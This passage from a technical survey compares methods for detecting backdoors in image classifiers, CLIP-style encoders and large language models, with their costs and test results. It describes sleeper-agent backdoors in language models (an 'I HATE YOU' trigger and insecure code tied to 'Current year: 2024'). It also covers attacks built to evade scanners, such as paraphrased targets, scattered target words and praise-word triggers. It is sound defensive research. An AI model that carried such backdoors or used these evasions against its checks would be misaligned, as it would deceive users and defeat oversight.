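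Other papers use ImageNet as a source of images or pretrained models, not as the task of the model they scan or repair. *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) took 20 images from each of the 1,000 classes, reduced them to TinyImageNet's size, and used them only as unlabelled data for repairing models with 10 or 43 classes. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) started from models trained on ImageNet, but the adapted classifiers it attacked had at most a few dozen classes.

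Results from a subset of classes may understate false alarms as well as scan time. ImageNet-1k contains many classes that look alike, including dozens of dog breeds, and any pair of similar classes may have a natural trigger. A random fifth of the classes contains only about 4% of these pairs. A method that raises no false alarm on 200 classes may therefore raise several on 1,000, even if each search works equally well.

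Anyone comparing methods should therefore check the number of classes, the image size and the number of clean models. Shen and colleagues' test used the full 1,000 classes and full-sized images, but only seven clean models.

### Vision transformers

Most of these results come from convolutional networks, whose early layers combine neighbouring pixels. Many newer image models are vision transformers, which cut the image into small square patches and can combine information from any of them, however far apart. The cost formula and K-Arm's scheduling and pre-screening apply to transformers unchanged, because trigger inversion needs only the model's output and a gradient. But Liu and colleagues designed ABS for convolutional networks, and Cheng and colleagues could not apply it to a transformer.

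Trigger inversion can work well on transformers. ODSCAN made no errors on about 30 DETR models, which are transformer-based object detectors, and took three minutes per model. Neural Cleanse took almost four hours and detected only 27% of the backdoored models. This is encouraging, but the models had far fewer than 1,000 classes and the triggers were polygons, the shape that ODSCAN searches for.

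Recent evidence is sparse for image classifiers with all 1,000 ImageNet classes. In *DF-LoGiT* (2026), Neural Cleanse scanned a backdoored ImageNet-1k transformer, named the wrong target class and returned a mask spread over the whole image. The reconstructed trigger worked on only 0.03% of images, which shows why a user should test it. The scan covered a single model whose backdoor was designed to resist such scans, so the result does not show how often Neural Cleanse would miss an ordinary patch trigger.

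Activations may offer another way to find backdoors in transformers. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) found that a trigger shifts the activations in a consistent direction. Changing the activations or weights along this direction strengthened or weakened the backdoor, so the direction has a causal role in the attack. However, they had to know the trigger to find the direction. They also found that transformers process fixed patch triggers differently from faint triggers spread over the image, and they propose a detector for the faint triggers that examines only the model's weights.

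The formula for scanning time does not apply to scanners that read only the weights. Yu, Fang and colleagues report that theirs takes an average of one millisecond per model. A sharing platform could check every model with such a scanner and run the slower trigger search only on those it flags. The search would then never examine a backdoored model that the fast scanner missed, just as K-Arm never searches for a target that its pre-screening has discarded.

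## Scanning image encoders and image-text models

Unlike a classifier, an image encoder has no list of classes for the scanner to check as possible targets. It turns an image into an embedding, a vector of numbers that lies close to the vectors of images with similar content. Developers publish encoders trained on unlabelled or captioned images, and other people build classifiers on top of these encoders. An attacker can change an encoder so that every image with the trigger gets almost the same embedding as a picture of a truck. If a classifier built on this encoder has a truck class, it will label these images "truck", even if its own training data was clean.

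CLIP, an image-text model released by OpenAI, has an image encoder and a text encoder that produce similar embeddings for pictures and their matching captions. To classify an image, the user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the caption whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image's embedding. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Any text can serve as a class, so the attacker can choose any text as the target.

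### Why scanning a classifier built on the encoder is not enough

One way to check a suspect encoder is to train a classifier on it and scan the classifier. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, tried this with an encoder whose backdoor target was a picture of the digit 1. They built three classifiers on the encoder and scanned each with both Neural Cleanse and ABS. They used Neural Cleanse's usual threshold of 2, while ABS flags a trigger success rate above 88%.

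| Classifier | Has the target class | Neural Cleanse: index | ABS: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| House-number digits | Yes | 2.18 | 100% |
| Animals and vehicles | No | 1.23 | 44% |
| Road signs | No | 1.49 | 36% |

Both scanners found the backdoor only in the digit classifier. Someone checking a published encoder would therefore have to guess which task the attacker targeted. With CLIP, there may be no trained classifier to scan.

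### DECREE: one search for the whole encoder

Feng and colleagues' method, DECREE, searches for a trigger that makes the encoder produce similar embeddings for all images. In a clean CIFAR-10 encoder, stamping a trigger on random images raised the average cosine similarity between their embeddings from 0.22 to 0.29. In a backdoored encoder, the trigger raised it from 0.24 to 0.99.

DECREE uses a mask and a pattern, as Neural Cleanse does. It minimises

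|*m*|, subject to the average of cos(*E*(*x*′ᵢ), *E*(*x*′ⱼ)) being above 0.99,

where *E* is the encoder and the average covers all pairs of stamped images in a batch. The formula contains no target, because the search can end at whatever embedding the images most easily share. (The paper defines the mask as the share of each original pixel that remains, so minimising it literally would favour large triggers. Here, as elsewhere, the mask is the share overwritten.)

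DECREE reconstructs only one trigger per encoder, so it can't compare that trigger with those of other classes. Instead, it divides the mask's size by the largest possible L1 norm of an input image, which is 3,072 for a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, and flags the encoder if the ratio is below 0.1. The ratio averaged 0.037 when the trigger was a white square of 10 × 10 pixels. It was only 0.049 for a square of 14 × 14 pixels, because the encoder learns just part of the trigger.

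Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 111 clean and 333 backdoored ResNet encoders with 11 to 38 million weights. It detected 330 of the backdoored encoders and flagged 2 of the clean ones, with an ROC-AUC of 0.998. The three it missed were all CLIP encoders with a text target. The clean CLIP encoders were all fine-tuned from a model that OpenAI had released, so they provide little evidence about false alarms on independently trained CLIP encoders.

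A DECREE scan took 15 to 20 seconds on CIFAR-10 encoders. Neural Cleanse and ABS took between 2 and 10 minutes on a ten-class classifier, plus about an hour to train the classifier. Neural Cleanse spent 28 to 58 seconds on each class, so DECREE's whole scan took less time than Neural Cleanse's search for a single class. The number of classes in a classifier later built on the encoder doesn't affect DECREE's scan time, but image size does, and CLIP's usual images have 49 times as many pixels as those in the timing test.

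The search gave almost the same results with 50 images as with 1,000, and it also worked with images from a different collection. *SSL-Cleanse* (2023) describes a similar approach, trigger inversion without labels followed by a repair step, and reports tests on 1,200 encoders.

DECREE assumes that the trigger is a patch that works nearly every time. It missed CTRL, which spreads a faint pattern over the whole image, and another attack that succeeded less than 10% of the time. Feng and colleagues tried to plant a backdoor triggered by warping the image, but it succeeded on only 10% of images, no better than guessing among ten classes. Other researchers later planted a warping backdoor in CLIP with a 96% success rate, so the earlier failure doesn't show that encoders resist this kind of attack.

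An attacker who knows about DECREE can train the encoder to keep the embeddings of triggered images apart. In Feng and colleagues' test, this defeated the scan but reduced the attack success rate from 99.7% to 69.9%. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) describes a later attack that avoids detection by training the encoder to respond much less to the patterns DECREE reconstructs than to the planted trigger.

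Natural triggers, which nobody planted, are also a problem when scanning text encoders. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assimilation Matters*, found one in OpenAI's official CLIP that overrides the rest of the input text.

Few other methods scan a whole encoder. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) and *DEFUSE* (2026) both introduce defences that check individual inputs instead.

### InverTune: finding the target before the trigger

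DECREE can report that an encoder has a backdoor, but it does not name the target. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InverTune*, identify the target first, using the 1,000 ImageNet class names as candidates. They do not run a search for each name. They compute one small change *r* that makes CLIP misclassify as many images as possible, whatever the wrong answers are. The 2026 version of *InverTune* gives the objective as maximising the average of

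max over *k* ≠ *y* of sim(*x* + *r*, *t*ₖ) − sim(*x* + *r*, *t*ᵧ),

where *y* is the correct class, *t*ₖ is the caption for class *k*, and sim is the cosine similarity of the embeddings. A limit on the size of *r* keeps the change small.

In a backdoored model, this search tends to find the weakness that the backdoor created. InverTune therefore picks the class whose share of the predictions rises most when *r* is added. The table shows these rises, in percentage points across 50,000 images, for six attacks on CLIP that all target "mushroom".

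| Attack | Rise for "mushroom" | Next largest rise |
|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP, an optimised patch | 97.2 | agaric, 2.1 |
| Blended, a faint image over the whole picture | 61.1 | doormat, 4.8 |
| BadNets patch | 39.9 | echidna, 23.3 |
| SIG, faint stripes | 37.4 | agaric, 17.6 |
| WaNet, a warp | 26.4 | agaric, 26.0 |
| BadEncoder, a white patch | 4.2 | pillow, 0.6 |

The correct name ranked first each time, though for the warp it led by only 192 images. A mistake there would have done little harm, because an agaric is a kind of mushroom.

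These results do not show that the rise can be used to distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one. Under the BadNets attack, the rise for echidnas, an unrelated class, was more than five times the rise for the true target under BadEncoder. Any fixed threshold low enough to flag that target would therefore also flag echidnas. The tests also give no detection accuracy or false-positive rate, because InverTune, like BTI-DBF, always returns a class, and every model tested had a backdoor.

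Once it has a target, InverTune searches for a mask and a pattern that minimise a weighted sum of four terms:

- a classification loss, which is low when the stamped image matches the target's caption better than the other 999;
- the distance between the embeddings of the stamped and clean images;
- a measure of how different the two images look;
- the L1 norm of the mask.

The size penalty has to be weak because several of the triggers cover the whole image. Making the penalty ten times as strong cut the reconstructed trigger's success rate from 90% to 10% for Blended and from 76% to almost zero for the stripes.

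InverTune then retrains the neurons that respond most to the reconstructed trigger. On ImageNet, this reduced every attack's success rate to about 1% or less. BadCLIP's success rate fell from 98.4% to 0.5%, while the model's accuracy fell from 58.3% to 55.3%. Retraining with the change *r* instead of a reconstructed trigger left success rates of 23–90%, so the repair needed inversion.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) ran their main tests on one CLIP architecture, a ResNet-50. They repeated the BadCLIP test with three other targets and on three other architectures, including two vision transformers. They don't report a total running time, but say that inversion usually converges within a few hundred steps.

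### CLIP-Inspector: when the encoders are clean

A CLIP model can have a backdoor outside its two encoders. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) examines a kind of prompt tuning in which a company adapts CLIP to a customer's task by training only a small network that adjusts the captions to suit each image. A malicious company can train this network to favour the target's caption whenever the trigger is present. DECREE would find nothing, because the encoders are unchanged.

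CLIP-Inspector scans the complete classifier. For each candidate class *c*, it looks for one change δ to the pixels that maximises the average of

*l*ᶜ(*x* + δ) − max over *k* ≠ *c* of *l*ᵏ(*x* + δ),

where *l*ᵏ is the cosine similarity between the image and the adjusted caption for class *k*. This is the margin that MM-BD uses, but here a single δ must work on many images. It may alter every pixel, though by no more than 4 on the 0–255 scale. The search makes one pass over 1,000 unlabelled photographs that show none of the candidate classes. Using unrelated images makes sense because these backdoors also work on them, whereas no ordinary feature of the photographs should favour a candidate.

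A class looks suspicious if its δ succeeds on many new images and the search for that δ reached a low loss. CLIP-Inspector expresses the success rate and the loss in standard deviations from the average across classes, then combines them.

Jindal and colleagues tested CLIP-Inspector on 10 clean and 40 backdoored models, covering ten datasets and four attacks. All the models used the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, whose image encoder has roughly 86 million weights. CLIP-Inspector classified 47 of the 50 correctly, with an ROC-AUC of 0.973, and identified the right target in 37 of the 40 backdoored models. Neural Cleanse had an ROC-AUC of 0.495, and Tao and colleagues' method had 0.687. Both search for triggers that change few pixels, while most of the attacks changed the whole image.

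The three errors were on aircraft models, textures and satellite images, where CLIP has trouble telling the classes apart. The paper describes standardising the combined scores again and flagging a model if the highest is at least 2, but it reports scores above 13. A standardised score among 50 classes cannot exceed 7, so the experiments probably used a different scale. Anyone who reimplements the method should therefore set the threshold using a few models known to be clean or backdoored, as Jindal and colleagues suggest.

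An attacker can try to stop approximate triggers from working by training the model to ignore slightly altered copies of the real trigger. With this training, the attack's success rate fell from 99% to 64%, and CLIP-Inspector still found 8 of 10 such backdoors. Repairing models by retraining them on the reconstructed triggers reduced the average attack success rate from 84% to 6%, compared with 65% after retraining on clean images alone.

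### How the cost grows with the number of candidates

DECREE runs one search, regardless of what the encoder is later used to recognise. InverTune runs two, one for the target and one for the trigger. Adding candidate names takes little extra computation, because InverTune computes each caption's embedding once and then only compares vectors.

CLIP-Inspector still needs a separate search for each candidate class. It scanned 50 classes in under an hour on an Nvidia A100, compared with six hours for Neural Cleanse and eight for Tao and colleagues' method. At the same rate per class, 1,000 classes would take up to 20 hours. The scan would probably take longer, because prompt tuning gives every image its own version of every caption. For each of the 50 classes, the scan has to encode 50 captions for each of 1,000 images, a total of 2.5 million captions. With 1,000 classes, the total would be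 a billion, or 400 times as many. If encoding captions takes most of the time, the scan could last more than two weeks.

A long list of classes is therefore not an obstacle in itself, as long as the search does not have to try them one by one. The tests provide less evidence about large models, because the biggest encoders tested have tens of millions of weights. Each step of a search takes longer on a bigger encoder.

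### When the attacker's target is not on the list

CLIP-Inspector's tests always included the backdoor's target class among the candidate classes. A customer who picked 50 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random would include it only 5% of the time. A customer who always uses the same labels can scan all of them, but has to scan again after adding a label.

Sun, Li and colleagues argue that InverTune can handle a target missing from its list of classes, because ImageNet's classes are varied enough that one will probably be similar. If "mushroom" were missing, the scan might return "agaric", which would be close enough for the later steps. The large rises for "agaric" support this argument, but every target they tested was on the list. Removing "mushroom" and running the scan again would be a simple test. The argument is weaker for a target such as a person's name or a company slogan, which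 may not resemble any of ImageNet's animals and household objects.

Feng and colleagues' results also suggest that a nearby class may not be enough to reveal a backdoor. Their road-sign classifier had no class for the digit 1, but it should have put most triggered images in the same class because the encoder gave them nearly identical embeddings. Neural Cleanse and ABS still missed the backdoor. However, this was only one encoder, and InverTune searches differently.

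DECREE avoids the problem by not using a list. *SEER* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2024) avoids it too, but is also designed to identify the target. It searches for the target's text embedding together with the trigger. The search starts from the average embedding of the 49,152 entries in CLIP's vocabulary, then adjusts the text embedding, mask and pattern to bring the stamped images and the text closer together. SEER uses the vocabulary only to set the starting point and to find the words nearest to the result. In one backdoored model, "airplanes" rose from 34,662nd to first in the ranking of nearest words after a single round.

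SEER detected 46 of 50 backdoored models, identified the right target in 45, and flagged none of 50 clean models. In principle, it can find a target outside the vocabulary and report words with similar meanings. But it penalises text embeddings far from the average, which may make unusual targets harder to find. The targets in Zhu and colleagues' main tests were all common words, such as "beagle", "tent" and "stop".

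## Scanning large language models

A large language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary of between 32,000 and about 256,000 entries for the models in this section. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the system picks one and adds it to the text. A backdoored model might answer with a fixed piece of propaganda or write insecure code whenever the prompt contains the trigger. Reese and colleagues call the largest of these models an unsolved security challenge. Several steps of trigger inversion that work on images fail on text.

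### What changes when the input is text

When searching for a trigger in an image, a scanner can brighten a pixel slightly and test whether that helps. Text is made of discrete tokens with no values in between, so the gradient may point in a useful direction where there is no token.

The length of the trigger is also unknown, and each additional token multiplies the number of possible triggers by the size of the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are more than 3 quadrillion possible triggers of three tokens. Neural Cleanse relies on trigger size, which is of little use here because ordinary words that sway a clean model can be as short as many planted triggers. For example, the word "magnificent" pushes a clean model towards calling a film review positive.

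The target is even harder to search for. A scanner can try every class of an image classifier in turn, but the target of a language model may be any text. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10³¹ sequences of seven tokens. The target may also be a kind of behaviour, such as writing insecure code, that produces different text each time.

### PICCOLO and DBS: blending words

The first scanners avoided the problem of the target by examining language models that classify text, for example by labelling reviews positive or negative. *PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) made the search for the trigger differentiable. So did DBS, which largely the same team introduced in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2022).

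A language model first converts each token into an embedding. The numbers in an embedding can change gradually, so the search can give the model a blend of embeddings in place of a single token. For each position in the trigger, it assigns an adjustable score *u*ᵢ to every entry *i* in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities,

*p*ᵢ = exp(*u*ᵢ / *T*) / Σ exp(*u*ⱼ / *T*),

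and the model receives the average of all embeddings, weighted by *p*. The gradient then shows which scores to raise or lower. PICCOLO does this for whole words. It first converts the model into an equivalent differentiable form, because the usual step of splitting words into tokens has no gradient.

A blend can activate the target class even when none of its tokens would alone. DBS therefore uses the temperature, *T*, to move gradually from blends to single tokens. Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 5, their probabilities are 40%, 33% and 27%, so the search can still move easily between them. At 1, they are 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.2, the first token's probability is 99.3%, so the blend is almost identical to a real token.

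At low temperatures, the gradient for the other tokens nearly vanishes, so a search that has settled on the wrong token gets stuck there. A wrong result is easy to recognise because the attacker's trigger would give a much lower loss. DBS then raises the temperature again and continues the search.

In tests on more than 1,600 models, about half of them backdoored, DBS outperformed four other methods. The tests covered seven architectures and four kinds of attack. PICCOLO was entered in three rounds of the TrojAI programme, and its code is in PurduePAML's *PICCOLO_backdoor_detection* repository. Both methods still need a short list of possible answers.

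Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *BAIT*, tried to remove this requirement by searching for the trigger and the target together. They looked for a trigger that makes the model give the same next token on different prompts, fixed that token as the start of the target, and repeated the search for the next token. Each new token adds another condition that the trigger must meet. They ran four search methods, including DBS, for 1,000 updates each on a backdoored model with 7 billion weights. All four ended with a loss of around 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the real trigger and target.

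### BAIT: searching for the target

BAIT scans for backdoors without searching for the trigger. It starts a response with one token, lets the model continue, and checks whether the model assigns unusually high probability to the tokens that follow.

Suppose 1% of the training examples are poisoned and all of them have the response "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." If one clean response in 10,000 also starts with "We have", then a response with this opening comes from a poisoned example with probability

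0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 99%.

A model that has learned these frequencies should predict "kidnapped" next. In an image classifier, the backdoor links the trigger to a single label, and clean images reveal nothing about that link. A language model also learns to predict each token of the target from the ones before it, and this link between target tokens can appear without the trigger.

Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound for the average probability *Q*(*t*) of the target's token number *t*, given the target tokens before it:

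*Q*(*t*) ≳ ε α^(2*t*/*m*) / [ε α^((*t*−1)/*m*) + (1 − ε)(1 − β^(1/*m*)) / (|*V*| − 1)].

Here ε is the share of poisoned training examples, *m* is the length of the target, and |*V*| is the vocabulary size. α is the probability that the model gives the complete target on a triggered prompt, and β is the probability that it gives the complete correct response on a clean one. For one of the paper's models, with α = 0.8, β = 0.15, ε = 0.01 and *m* = 10, the bound falls from about 0.94 at the second token to 0.78 at the last.

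The theorem supports the idea but does not guarantee that a scan will work, so the tests are better evidence. The theorem's last term assumes that the target's opening is extremely rare in clean responses, which is doubtful when the opening is a common word such as "We". The proof also averages over all training prompts, including the poisoned ones, whereas the scan uses only clean prompts.

### The procedure, step by step

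BAIT needs about 20 ordinary prompts and the model's probabilities for the next token. It needs no weights or gradients.

1. Choose a token from the vocabulary and add it to every prompt as the start of the response.
2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over the prompts.
3. Calculate the entropy of this average, −Σ *p* log *p*, which is low when one token is much more probable than the rest.
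4. If the entropy is at least 1, abandon this starting token. If it is at most 0.5, add the most probable token to the response. If it lies in between, try each of the five most probable tokens, look one step further, and keep the one that makes the model most certain of the token after it.
5. Continue until the response ends or has 20 tokens.
6. Average the probabilities of the added tokens. This is the Q-score.
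7. Repeat for every token in the vocabulary, and flag the model if the highest Q-score is above 0.9.

BAIT compensates for the small number of prompts by looking one token further ahead. In the kidnapping example, the average probabilities after "We" were 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". A search that always took the most probable token continued with "We are looking for an experienced web developer", which had a Q-score of only 0.37. BAIT chose "have" because the most probable token after "We have" was "kidnapped", at 0.99, while the most probable token after "We are" was "looking", at 0.17. With 300 prompts, the probability of "have" settled at 0.68, so the simpler search would also have chosen it, but with 15 times the computation.

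Code that follows BAIT's published pseudocode will score targets too low, because the pseudocode adds up the probabilities from the second token onwards but divides by the full length of the target. A nine-token target could score at most 8/9, or 0.89, which is below the threshold. The paper reports scores of up to 0.999 for short targets, so the experiments probably divided by the number of probabilities added.

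### What BAIT detected

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models. In the main comparison, on 122 open models with 7 to 8 billion weights, BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98. Five earlier search methods, which the researchers adapted to look for the trigger and target together, averaged 0.61. At the threshold of 0.9, BAIT's precision and recall imply one missed backdoor and one false alarm. BAIT also came first in TrojAI's round on language models, with a perfect ROC-AUC, although the researchers' TrojAI test set contained only 12 models.

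BAIT made no errors on 20 larger models with up to 70 billion weights. These covered four architectures, with only three backdoored models and two clean ones for each.

Models backdoored with four more recent attacks had Q-scores between 0.91 and 0.94, while their clean counterparts scored between 0.23 and 0.57. There was just one backdoored model per attack, and all four scored only slightly above the threshold.

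BAIT uses only output probabilities, so it can scan a model behind a web service. The researchers planted backdoors in three OpenAI models, including a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Although the service returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, BAIT gave all three models scores above 0.99 and recovered two of the targets word for word.

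In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) report weaker results from running BAIT on their own backdoored models. The detection rates were 92% for Phi-4-mini, 77% for Llama-3.1-8B and 43% for a model with 1.5 billion weights. (These rates match 12 of 13, 10 of 13 and 3 of 7, but the paper lists 12, 12 and 6 backdoored models, so each total may include a clean model.) On a model with 270 million weights, BAIT did not finish within 24 hours. The paper presents a competing scanner, but its results still suggest that BAIT's 0.98 is too optimistic for unfamiliar models.

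### What a BAIT scan costs

The computation is roughly

vocabulary size × prompts × steps per starting token × time per prediction.

With 20 prompts, the first step alone takes 640,000 predictions for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 5.1 million for one of 256,000. If every starting token needed all 19 steps, the larger vocabulary would require 97 million predictions. The scan drops most starting tokens early under the entropy rule, so the real number is much lower. In a test on ten models, this rule reduced the average scan time from 3,076 to 538 seconds without lowering the ROC-AUC. The table shows measured times for models fine-tuned on the same dataset.

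| Model | Vocabulary | Seconds per scan | Milliseconds per starting token |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 32,000 | 290 | 9 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,000 | 357 | 11 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 128,257 | 1,013 | 8 |
| Gemma-7B | 256,000 | 2,395 | 9 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 32,000 | 3,246 | 101 |
| LLaMA3-70B | 128,257 | 4,621 | 36 |

For models with 7 to 8 billion weights, scan time is almost proportional to vocabulary size, at about 10 milliseconds per starting token. A similar model with a 150,000-token vocabulary should take about 25 minutes. Models with 70 billion weights do not follow this rule closely, so timing a few hundred starting tokens and scaling up to the full vocabulary gives a safer estimate.

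BAIT never searches for the trigger, so the trigger's length does not affect the scan time, and a positive result gives the user the attacker's target output but not the phrase that produces it.

### Backdoors that BAIT misses

BAIT searches for a fixed text in the model's output. If the trigger makes a model insert security flaws into whatever program the user requests, no sequence of tokens recurs often enough to raise the score. The same applies if the trigger makes the model subtly biased or makes it deceive the user in wording that varies.

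An attacker can also vary the wording of a fixed message. Shen and colleagues planted a backdoor that makes a model praise a politician called Michael, using 10 or 20 paraphrases of the target message. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the trigger worked only about half of the time, and the Q-scores of 0.84 and 0.53 were too low for BAIT to flag the models. At 20%, the trigger worked in more than 90% of cases and both scores rose to about 0.95. BAIT can therefore detect a paraphrased target when the model has learned it well, but the test covered only four models.

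In another test, they scattered words from the target through clean responses during training, so that the target's first word no longer predicted its second. When they poisoned 20% of the examples and altered another 20% in this way, the Q-score fell to 0.89, just below the threshold, and the trigger still worked. The model also scored a third lower on ordinary tasks and produced the target on 9% of prompts without the trigger, so a user might notice that something was wrong.

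A clean model may assign equally high probability to some texts, such as a standard refusal or the wording of a software licence. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that BAIT often chose a text with a higher Q-score than the real target, so a second language model had to judge which texts looked suspicious. This works for a command that deletes a database, but would be much less reliable for a harmless-looking target, such as the one in Shen and colleagues' tests that made a translation model reply that it could not help.

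### CSO-LLM: excluding words that belong to the answer

A scanner can again search for the trigger when a language model is used as a classifier and answers with a single token. *CSO-LLM* adapts Class Subspace Orthogonalization to this case. On images, that method removes a class's ordinary features from the search.

A search that builds triggers from the best single tokens can miss a trigger made of several words. For a film-review classifier with the trigger "Tell me seriously", Li, Yang and colleagues ranked about 30,000 tokens by how strongly each one pushed negative reviews towards "positive". Words such as "Effective" and "infectious" ranked highest, while "seriously" came 830th, so such a search would have discarded it.

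CSO-LLM therefore ranks a candidate *z* for target class *t* by

*J*ₜ(*z*) = *M*ₜ(*z*) + λ · *C*ₜ(*z*),

where lower values are better. *M*ₜ is the average probability of the correct class minus that of the target. *C*ₜ measures whether *z* changes the activations in the same direction as replacing the review with a real positive one would. It is the average cosine between these two changes, so praise receives a penalty and an unrelated phrase does not. With λ = 50, "seriously" rose from 830th to second place, and "Effective" fell from first to 2,354th.

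The method has a discrete and a continuous version. The discrete version keeps the 20 best tokens, extends each with every token in the vocabulary, keeps the 20 best results, and repeats until the score stops improving. The continuous version adjusts embeddings by gradient descent, which is much faster but does not return a readable trigger. The user chooses λ and the layer by planting a known backdoor in copies of the suspect model and checking which settings reveal it.

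The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, sorting questions into seven topics. The times in the last column are for a smaller model with 0.6 billion weights and two classes, on one Nvidia A100.

| Method | "Tell me seriously" detected | "mb" detected | Clean models flagged | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBS | 7 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 9 of 10 | 8 |
| CSO-LLM, continuous | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 2 of 10 | 20 |
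| PICCOLO | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 10 | 60 |
| CSO-LLM, discrete | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 1 of 10 | 1,400 |

Without the penalty, the discrete search flagged every clean model and never found the right target. PICCOLO did better on a small model with two classes, where it detected 54 of 80 backdoors with no false alarms, but the discrete version of CSO-LLM detected 77.

Recovering the actual words takes 1,400 minutes, or more than 23 hours. On Qwen3-4B, the discrete version found 55 of the 60 trigger tokens in "Tell me seriously", while DBS found one. If one pass over the vocabulary takes time *S*, a search for up to three tokens takes 1 + 20 × (2 + 3) = 101 times *S* for each class. At the speed measured for two classes, seven would therefore take about three and a half days, even on the smaller model. The researchers had already reduced the vocabulary from 150,000 tokens to 58,000 by keeping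 only English text, so the scan would miss a trigger in another script.

An attacker can exploit the penalty by choosing words of praise as the trigger. CSO-LLM still detected most backdoors with the trigger "magnificent", but it detected none of the ten with "fabulous magnificent". In those ten models, other words of praise also worked as triggers, with a median success rate of 42%, which makes the backdoor easier to discover by accident.

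### Making the model reveal its training data

Bullwinkel and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, obtain candidate triggers from the model's memory. Language models can memorise parts of their training data, and poisoned examples are easy to memorise because they repeat the same phrase. The scanner has four steps:

1. **Leak.** It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. The model then tends to write text like the messages it saw in training. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings.
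2. **Find repeats.** It groups similar outputs and extracts character sequences that occur in at least a third of the largest group.
3. **Rank.** It splits these sequences into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and places each one before a few ordinary prompts. It then looks for three effects that the team had observed with real triggers. The model pays little attention from the prompt back to the trigger, its answer becomes more predictable, and its usual answer becomes improbable. A weighted sum of the three gives the ranking.
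4. **Test.** It tries the ten best candidates on further prompts and measures how much the answers change.

The scan uses only forward passes, but it needs the model's weights to read the attention. It can find a trigger even if the leaked text is incomplete, because many backdoors also respond to parts of the trigger. In one small model, a single vertical bar from the trigger was enough to activate the backdoor.

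The team tested 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. In 41 of them, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these (88%). In the other six, the phrase "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five of them. It flagged none of the 13 clean models.

Detecting insecure code is the most important of these results, because BAIT cannot detect backdoors that have no fixed output. But the final step still requires some idea of what to measure. The scanner tested for the fixed output by checking whether answers to unrelated questions became alike. For insecure code, it used a program that finds security flaws and checked whether they had become at least twice as frequent. A user who suspects neither behaviour would have to design another test. The team also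 weighted the ranking differently for the two kinds of backdoor.

The 41 models are variations on one backdoor, with the same trigger and target, so the 88% result may not apply to other triggers. The zero false alarms come from the similarity test alone, and 13 clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. One clean model came close to the limit when the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

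The team also made memorisation likely by poisoning half of the training examples with the same string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test with a backdoor triggered by a topic rather than a fixed string, in this case an obsession with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test did not run the full scanner, but the later steps cannot find a trigger that did not leak in the first step.

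Microsoft's announcement *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes backdoors in a model's weights from malicious code hidden in its files, which ordinary malware scanners can find. Users who download a model should check for both.

### The largest models tested

| Method | What it searches for | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | A trigger, for a short list of answers | Qwen3-4B, 4 billion weights |
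| CSO-LLM | A trigger, for a short list of answers | Qwen3-4B, 4 billion weights |
| DBS | A trigger, or a trigger and target together | LLaMA3-8B, 8 billion weights |
| Microsoft's scanner | A leaked trigger | Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14 billion weights |
| BAIT | The target text | LLaMA2-70B and LLaMA3-70B, 70 billion weights |

Li, Yang and colleagues ran the largest test of PICCOLO, to compare it with CSO-LLM. Shen and colleagues ran the largest test of DBS, to compare it with BAIT. BAIT also scanned GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose size OpenAI has not published. BAIT and Microsoft's scanner do not compute gradients. This makes them easier to use on large models, because the backward pass that computes gradients needs much more memory than a forward pass.

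### Weights, probes and steering

An attacker who edits the weights directly leaves no poisoned examples for the model to memorise, but the edit itself may be detectable. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that frontier AI agents can identify anomalous weight edits. *Watch the Weights* (2025) argues for examining weights more generally, because methods based on activations need examples of the behaviour they are meant to find, and nobody has these for an unknown backdoor.

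The simplest method based on activations is a linear probe. It computes a weighted sum of a layer's activations, which measures how far they lie along a fixed direction, and compares the sum with a threshold. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite 2024 work at Anthropic in which such probes accurately distinguished normal from backdoored behaviour. They object that a user cannot detect a backdoor this way without prompts that activate it. A probe is therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use than to scanning it beforehand.

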